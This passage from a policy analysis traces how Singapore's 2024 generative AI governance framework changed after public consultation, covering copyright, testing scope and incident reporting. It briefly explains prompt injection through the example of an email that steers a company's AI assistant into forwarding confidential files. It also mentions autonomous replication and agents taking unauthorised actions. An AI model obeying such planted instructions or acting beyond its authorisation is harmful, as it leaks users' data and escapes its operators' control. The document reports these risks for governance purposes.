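### Copyright and the data analysis exception

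BSA asked the government to keep the exception in Singapore's Copyright Act for "computational data analysis", which includes training machine-learning models. Since 2021 the exception has let anyone, whether a commercial or non-commercial organisation, copy a work for this purpose without the owner's permission, as long as they have lawful access to it and do not, for example, get around a paywall. BSA considered existing law sufficient for cases where a model's output infringes copyright, and wanted works that people create with AI's help to remain eligible for protection.

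CCIA went further and asked IMDA to remove the draft's clause on consent from copyright owners, because the Copyright Act does not require AI developers to seek it. In the clause, IMDA and the Foundation had only observed that the use of copyright material and the issue of consent were "starting to raise concerns".

CCIA added that owners could still opt out through a protocol such as Google-Extended, which lets a website ask Google not to use its content for AI. However, *Public Consultation on Artificial Intelligence and Singapore’s Intellectual Property Regime* (2026), by the law ministry (MinLaw) and the intellectual property office (IPOS), explains that such instructions in a site's robots.txt file are not legally binding. Contract terms that try to exclude the exception are void. An owner who wants legal backing has to control access to the work, for instance with a paywall or a password.

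The closest substitute for the copyright owners' own submissions is a footnote in the final framework. In it, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation report that owners want payment for the use of their works in training, fear that AI systems will compete with them, and favour licensing and a right to opt out of legal exceptions. Others argue that training does not use a work's creative expression, that developers could hardly get consent from every owner, and that models would perform worse without the material. IMDA and the Foundation name no one on either side, so it is unclear how much of the footnote came from the consultation.

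Copyright owners have made their case more fully elsewhere. Asia IP's *Copyright exception rules in Singapore need to be clarified* (2024) reports that the MPA, which represents film studios, asked the US Trade Representative in October 2024 to press Singapore for clearer rules and an opt-out. Complete Music Update (2024), covering the same filing, described the risk that AI companies will base themselves in Singapore to avoid copyright obligations in other countries. The MPA made these arguments to win American trade pressure and may have written to IMDA in quite different terms.

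The International Intellectual Property Alliance, whose members include the MPA and the main American associations for records and books, told a separate Singaporean consultation that it opposed letting people bypass access controls for data analysis (IIPA, 2024). According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2025), the government rejected technology companies' proposals to allow this because it would undermine the condition of lawful access and the market for licences.

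IIPA was still unsatisfied in January 2026, when its *2026 Special 301 Report on Copyright Protection and Enforcement* complained that the exception does not expressly distinguish commercial from non-commercial use and is unclear about which activities it covers. MinLaw and IPOS answered much of this in August 2026, saying that the exception covers training generative AI, including for commercial purposes, but does not excuse infringing output from a model. They acknowledged that stakeholders disagreed about the exception's scope and asked whether the Act needed clearer wording.

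BSA and CCIA were therefore right about the law, but this does not answer the copyright owners' main complaint, that the law lets AI companies profit from their work without paying them. Voluntary guidance could not have changed the Copyright Act, but it could have recommended that developers disclose their use of copyrighted material, as IMDA and Aicadium had suggested in June 2023.

CCIA thought the draft had too much about copyright, but commentators outside the industry thought it had too little. The lawyer George Hwang told Asia IP that the draft did not settle whether responsible use requires developers to clear all their training material first, or who owns what a machine creates. Enriquez found no concrete proposal on copyright in the draft, but accepted its call for continued dialogue.

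### How prescriptive the framework should be

All three technology groups wanted the framework to stay flexible. In a press release, CCIA (2024) praised the draft as "not overly prescriptive" and urged IMDA to keep it that way. Its submission asked IMDA to remove the references to EU law. CCIA argued that the two liability directives were not yet in force and that the effects of the AI Act would take years to appear. It also thought the Act's 15-day deadline for reporting serious incidents was too short for a meaningful investigation, although a company could report an incident first and finish investigating later.

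CCIA recommended the White House commitments as a model instead of the liability directives. The commitments dated only from 2023, so the objection that nobody yet knew the effects also applied to them. BSA did not raise that objection to the AI Act, and cited its agreed text to support making deployers responsible for high-risk uses.

BSA proposed limiting obligations to organisations that develop or deploy high-risk systems, such as those that make consequential decisions about a person's housing, job, credit, education, healthcare or insurance. Companies would assess the impact of such systems and publicly affirm that they had done so. They would also set up internal review, such as an ethics committee, for high-risk uses. BSA was asking for more formal procedures for these uses than the draft contained.

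BSA defined risk by use, which is hard to apply to a general-purpose model because it has no single use. Under BSA's approach, the developer of a model used in thousands of low-risk products might have few duties, even though a fault in the model could affect all of them. The risk of such widespread faults was one of the reasons for new guidance.

ACT | The App Association wanted a flexible, risk-based and cost-effective model that was workable for small developers. In its letter, it asked IMDA to align the framework with its own AI policy principles, which it attached, but it did not identify any passage in the draft that it wanted to change. ACCA was satisfied with the level of detail. It was more concerned about regulatory differences between countries, which raise the cost of doing business, and wanted as much alignment as possible.

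The calls for firmer rules came from the two public commentators, neither of whom is on the list of people thanked. In the RSIS commentary, Enriquez welcomed the draft's attention to sustainability but wanted strict requirements for developers to report their energy use and carbon emissions. Hwang noted that the guidelines had no enforcement mechanism, and argued that the principle of accountability should set a clear point at which development of an AI system must stop if its use could lead to obvious, direct and immediate harm.

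## What changed in the text released on 30 May 2024

IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation finished the framework eleven weeks after the consultation closed. Deputy Prime Minister Heng Swee Keat announced it on 30 May 2024 at the opening of Asia Tech x Singapore, an annual technology event. That morning he also presented a national quantum strategy and a roadmap for greener data centres (Heng, 2024, *DPM Heng Swee Keat at the Asia Tech x Singapore 2024*). According to The Nation's *S’pore launches new governance framework for generative AI* (2024), a reprint from The Straits Times, IMDA and the Foundation had consulted some 70 organisations, close to the 66 in the acknowledgements.

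The next day, Josephine Teo described three sets of government policy tools: laws, research into risks, and practical guidance such as the framework (Teo, 2024, *Opening Keynote by Minister Josephine Teo at Asia Tech x Artificial Intelligence*). Teo said that Singapore had no immediate plans for an overarching AI law, and that the framework set a baseline for companies that develop or deploy AI "regardless of their size or resources".

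The AI Verify Foundation's own file of the final text is dated 6 June, but it contains the same guidance as the 30 May edition. Only the acknowledgements differ. The earlier edition has 82 names, and the later one adds the online retailer Lazada, the testing firm Resaro and the law professor Simon Chesterman.

### The edits

IMDA and the Foundation kept all nine dimensions and most of the sentences in them. The table compares the main text of the January draft, from AGORA, with the final version from the AI Verify Foundation.

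| Dimension | January draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Two proposed EU liability directives would help injured people "if adopted" | Drops "if adopted" and calls one of them "soon-to-be approved" |
| Data | Training on copyright material, and the question of consent, raise concerns | The concerns are particularly about payment and licensing |
| Trusted development and deployment | A food label with seven items | The label is a baseline, and developers of customised or advanced models can consider disclosing more |
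| Incident reporting | Channels for reporting flaws, and time to fix them | Adds continuous monitoring, to catch malfunctions before users notice |
| Incident reporting | Reporting on the model of cybersecurity | Adds that the principles should be harmonised with existing reporting regimes |
| Testing and assurance | A reliable method and an independent tester | Adds the scope of testing |
| Security | Describes prompt attacks as distinct to generative AI | Leaves the passage out |
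| Content provenance | Watermarks and cryptographic records | Adds that the technology will probably need enforcement mechanisms behind it |
| Safety and alignment R&D | Risks "including catastrophic risks" | Present risks, such as bias and hallucination, and future catastrophic ones |
| AI for public good | The power that AI hardware needs, and AI's carbon footprint | Energy and water, with the footprint of both training and inference (running a finished model) |

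Footnotes are harder to compare because AGORA's copy of the draft omits them, along with the boxes, so a footnote in the final text may not be new. AGORA's copy does retain one stray footnote number, 11, for the note on data poisoning (planting false content in training data). That note is number 14 in the final text, so IMDA and the Foundation must have added at least three notes before it. Two of these appear to be caveats in the accountability section that the details of dividing responsibility "will need to be worked out gradually" and that no-fault insurance for AI "warrants further study".

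Most of the additions are a sentence or less, and several raise a problem without proposing a solution. The new wording on copyright, ten words long, acknowledges that copyright owners want payment and licences, but the framework still recommends that policymakers encourage dialogue. IMDA and the Foundation did not restore the June 2023 suggestion that developers might disclose their use of copyrighted material.

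The new sentence on monitoring is in a passage for AI developers, but whether they can follow it depends on how they release their models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for a sudden rise in wrong answers, but if a hospital downloads an open model and runs it privately, only the hospital sees the answers. The final text does not divide monitoring between developers and deployers, although the accountability section would be a natural place to do so.

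The sentence on existing reporting regimes addresses the problem of duplicate reporting. If a hospital's AI system leaks patient records, the hospital may already have to report the leak under data protection or cybersecurity rules. A separate AI regime with its own threshold and deadline could make it report the same event again in a different form. IMDA and the Foundation still did not define a "severe AI incident", but a new footnote points to work on common definitions at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

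The May text dropped a passage on prompt attacks from the security section. In a prompt attack, someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email telling a company's AI assistant to forward confidential files. In January, IMDA and the Foundation had described these attacks as "injected through the model architecture", which is wrong because the attacker changes the model's input, not its architecture. They made a similar correction in the executive summary, changing threats "injected through the models themselves" to threats "against the models themselves". They may have removed the passage because it was inaccurate, rather than because they thought the danger was small.

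Some of its content remains elsewhere in the final text. The draft warned that attackers could extract sensitive information, and the food label's entry on safety measures now gives "safeguarding the exfiltration of sensitive data" as an example, presumably meaning protecting the data from theft. Input filters for unsafe prompts also remain. But the final text no longer explains what an attacker could gain from a prompt, an explanation that a small company would have found useful.

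The section on safety research changed partly in emphasis. The January text gave catastrophic risks as the only example of what people's ability to control AI must keep pace with. The May text puts bias and hallucination first and uses the word "future" for catastrophic risks, which brings it closer to the June 2023 paper's focus on the present. IMDA and the Foundation gave no evidence about when catastrophic risks might arise. They kept the call for early tests of dangerous abilities such as autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself without human help.

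They also added a passage connecting the new framework to the one from 2020, whose principles "continue to be relevant and are extended here". Explainability was one of those principles, so its continued absence from the list of core principles at the end of the final text was probably not a rejection of the idea. Security had replaced it in that list in January.

### Third-party testing in the three texts

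The proposal for outside testing developed over time. In their June 2023 paper, IMDA and Aicadium argued that outside testers add credibility and can find biases or flaws. They did not discuss how this testing should relate to developers' own tests.

In January 2024, IMDA and the Foundation called third-party testing "complementary" and divided the subject into how to test and who should do it. Under the first, they called for a method that was "reliable and consistent". In May they extended that phrase to cover "specifying the scope of testing to complement internal testing", and added a sentence saying that the scope could become standard as the field develops. In a footnote to this new sentence, they proposed robustness and fairness as a starting baseline, with reproducibility and data governance as possible additions.

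For example, an insurer's staff might check that its AI claims assistant quotes the policy documents correctly. Under the January wording, the insurer would look for an independent tester with a sound method. Under the May wording, it would also decide what the tester should cover that its staff had not, such as whether the assistant treats similar claims from different groups of customers alike. Deciding the scope saves money and lets anyone who reads the results see what the tester examined.

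The new clause fits requests from two respondents that disagreed about outside testing. ACCA, the accountants' body, had asked for "what to test" to be added to the other two questions. BSA, the software trade group, had asked for this dimension to include internal testing.

Neither ACCA nor BSA got everything it asked for. ACCA had meant the parts of a system that an audit covers, but the new footnote lists qualities to test for. An auditor could follow it and still not examine the model underneath the insurer's assistant. IMDA and the Foundation included internal testing, which BSA preferred, alongside outside testing, but kept the sentence that calls independence "key" to objective results.

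### Why a match does not prove a cause

The consultation had some effect on the text. IMDA and the Foundation describe their planned next steps as "building on the feedback received", and Rajah & Tann Asia's *On the Cutting Edge* (2024) reports that they issued the final version after "considering and applying" the comments. Neither statement links a specific comment to a specific edit.

The clause on testing could have come from ACCA, BSA, both, or someone whose comments are not public. Ernst & Young, KPMG and Resaro are on the list of contributors, and firms that sell testing or auditing have an interest in a clear scope. The idea was also partly present already, since calling an outside test "complementary" implies that it is used alongside something else.

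IMDA and the Foundation also had their own reasons. On 31 May, Teo launched Project Moonshot, an open-source toolkit that combines benchmarks, red teaming and recommended baselines for testing generative AI. The Foundation had already tried it out with several member companies. Anyone building such a toolkit has to decide what to test, whether or not an accountants' association asks them to. The baseline in the footnote was also familiar to them, because their older AI Verify toolkit already had tests for robustness and fairness.

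Other edits also have more than one possible explanation. Jose Miguelito Enriquez, the RSIS commentator, had wanted developers to report their energy use and emissions, and the final text covers more of AI's environmental impact. But Heng launched the government's roadmap for greener data centres in the same speech as the framework, so the government was already working on the issue. The new sentence on enforcing content provenance might reflect public comments, or it might reflect the government's intention to legislate on deepfakes, which Teo stated on 31 May.

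Some matches are weaker than they appear. ACCA wanted alignment between countries, but the sentence containing "harmonised" in the section on incidents is about fitting AI incidents into existing reporting regimes. A country could do that while its rules remained quite different from its neighbours'.

No published submission asked for the copyright edit. CCIA, a technology trade group, had asked IMDA to delete the clause on consent, but the final text expanded it. The list of contributors includes record companies' and film studios' associations, which would have welcomed the new words. Given their positions elsewhere, they probably asked for something similar, though this is an inference from their interests.

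ACCA and BSA each got part of what they wanted in the clause on testing. It is reasonable to think that their comments helped, but the evidence does not prove it. Better evidence would be a reply from IMDA to each comment, a draft with dated changes, or distinctive wording that appears first in one submission and then in the final text. The clause on testing has no such wording.

### What stayed despite objections

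The passages that did not change are easier to interpret in at least one respect, because a respondent asked for a change and did not get it. It is still unknown whether IMDA and the Foundation rejected the argument or gave it little thought.

BSA had disputed the statement that model developers know most about "their own models and how they are deployed". The final text keeps this claim, adding only a hyphen in "well-placed" and, it seems, the footnote about working out the details gradually. BSA had the stronger argument, because the developer of a widely used model cannot follow what thousands of customers do with it, especially when they run it on their own machines. IMDA and the Foundation could have dropped the words about deployment and still asked developers to lead the work, which BSA accepted.

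They also kept the risk thresholds above which governments would apply extra oversight to a model. BSA's view that risk depends on use would leave little room for such thresholds, because they apply to a model before anyone has chosen a use. The final text does not define the thresholds any more closely than the draft did, so a developer of an advanced model still could not tell whether they would affect its own model.

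IMDA and the Foundation also did not generally limit duties to high-risk uses, which was BSA's main request, or add the formal risk management programmes BSA had recommended. Some of the guidance varies with risk. For example, deployers should assess the context in which they use a model, and sectors can set stricter tests for uses such as medical diagnosis. But the label is "a standard baseline for all models", a description added after the consultation, and Teo similarly described the framework as a baseline for companies of every size. A common baseline is defensible for disclosure, since a deployer needs basic facts about a model before it can judge whether its own use is risky.

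CCIA fared worse on several specific points. The final text kept the references to EU law that CCIA had asked to have removed, and it now describes one directive as close to approval. It also contains a box on the EU AI Act's 15-day deadline for reporting serious incidents, which CCIA considered too short. The advice to download open models from "reputable platforms" also remains. CCIA did a little better on insurance, since the footnote calling for further study partly reflects its argument that the idea was premature.

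The May 2024 text also kept the phrase "required safety tests", although all three technology groups had wanted flexible guidance. IMDA and the Foundation added only that the industry could develop shared resources alongside the tests, such as advice on setting up red teams, and that models with very niche capabilities may need customised evaluations. These additions make testing easier to carry out, but it is still expected as much as before.

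### The promised guidelines

At the end of the final text, IMDA and the Foundation called the framework a "first step" and promised "implementation guidelines and resources" based on the nine dimensions. On its web page, the Foundation says more detailed guidelines are planned under each dimension. Most of the follow-up has been about testing. Later in 2024, Teo announced safety guidelines for model developers and application deployers as part of AI Verify, in *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at the Personal Data Protection Week*. By 2026, IMDA listed a "Testing Starter Kit for LLM Apps", Project Moonshot and a testing framework among its AI safety resources. That framework, AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, covers 11 principles, including explainability. For each principle, it gives the outcomes a company should aim for, the steps towards them and the documents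 that would prove the company had taken those steps.

These resources put much of the testing dimension into practice, but none covers how to compensate injured users or set the risk thresholds. IMDA's next large document was a separate Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which Teo announced at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 (FutureCIO, *Singapore unveils new Model AI governance framework for agentic AI*, 2026). It concerns AI agents, which can carry out tasks as well as produce content, and so may take actions that nobody authorised. *Singapore Launches Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) lists the framework's four areas as risk assessment, human accountability, technical safeguards and transparency towards users. IMDA treats the framework as a living document and has invited feedback and case studies.
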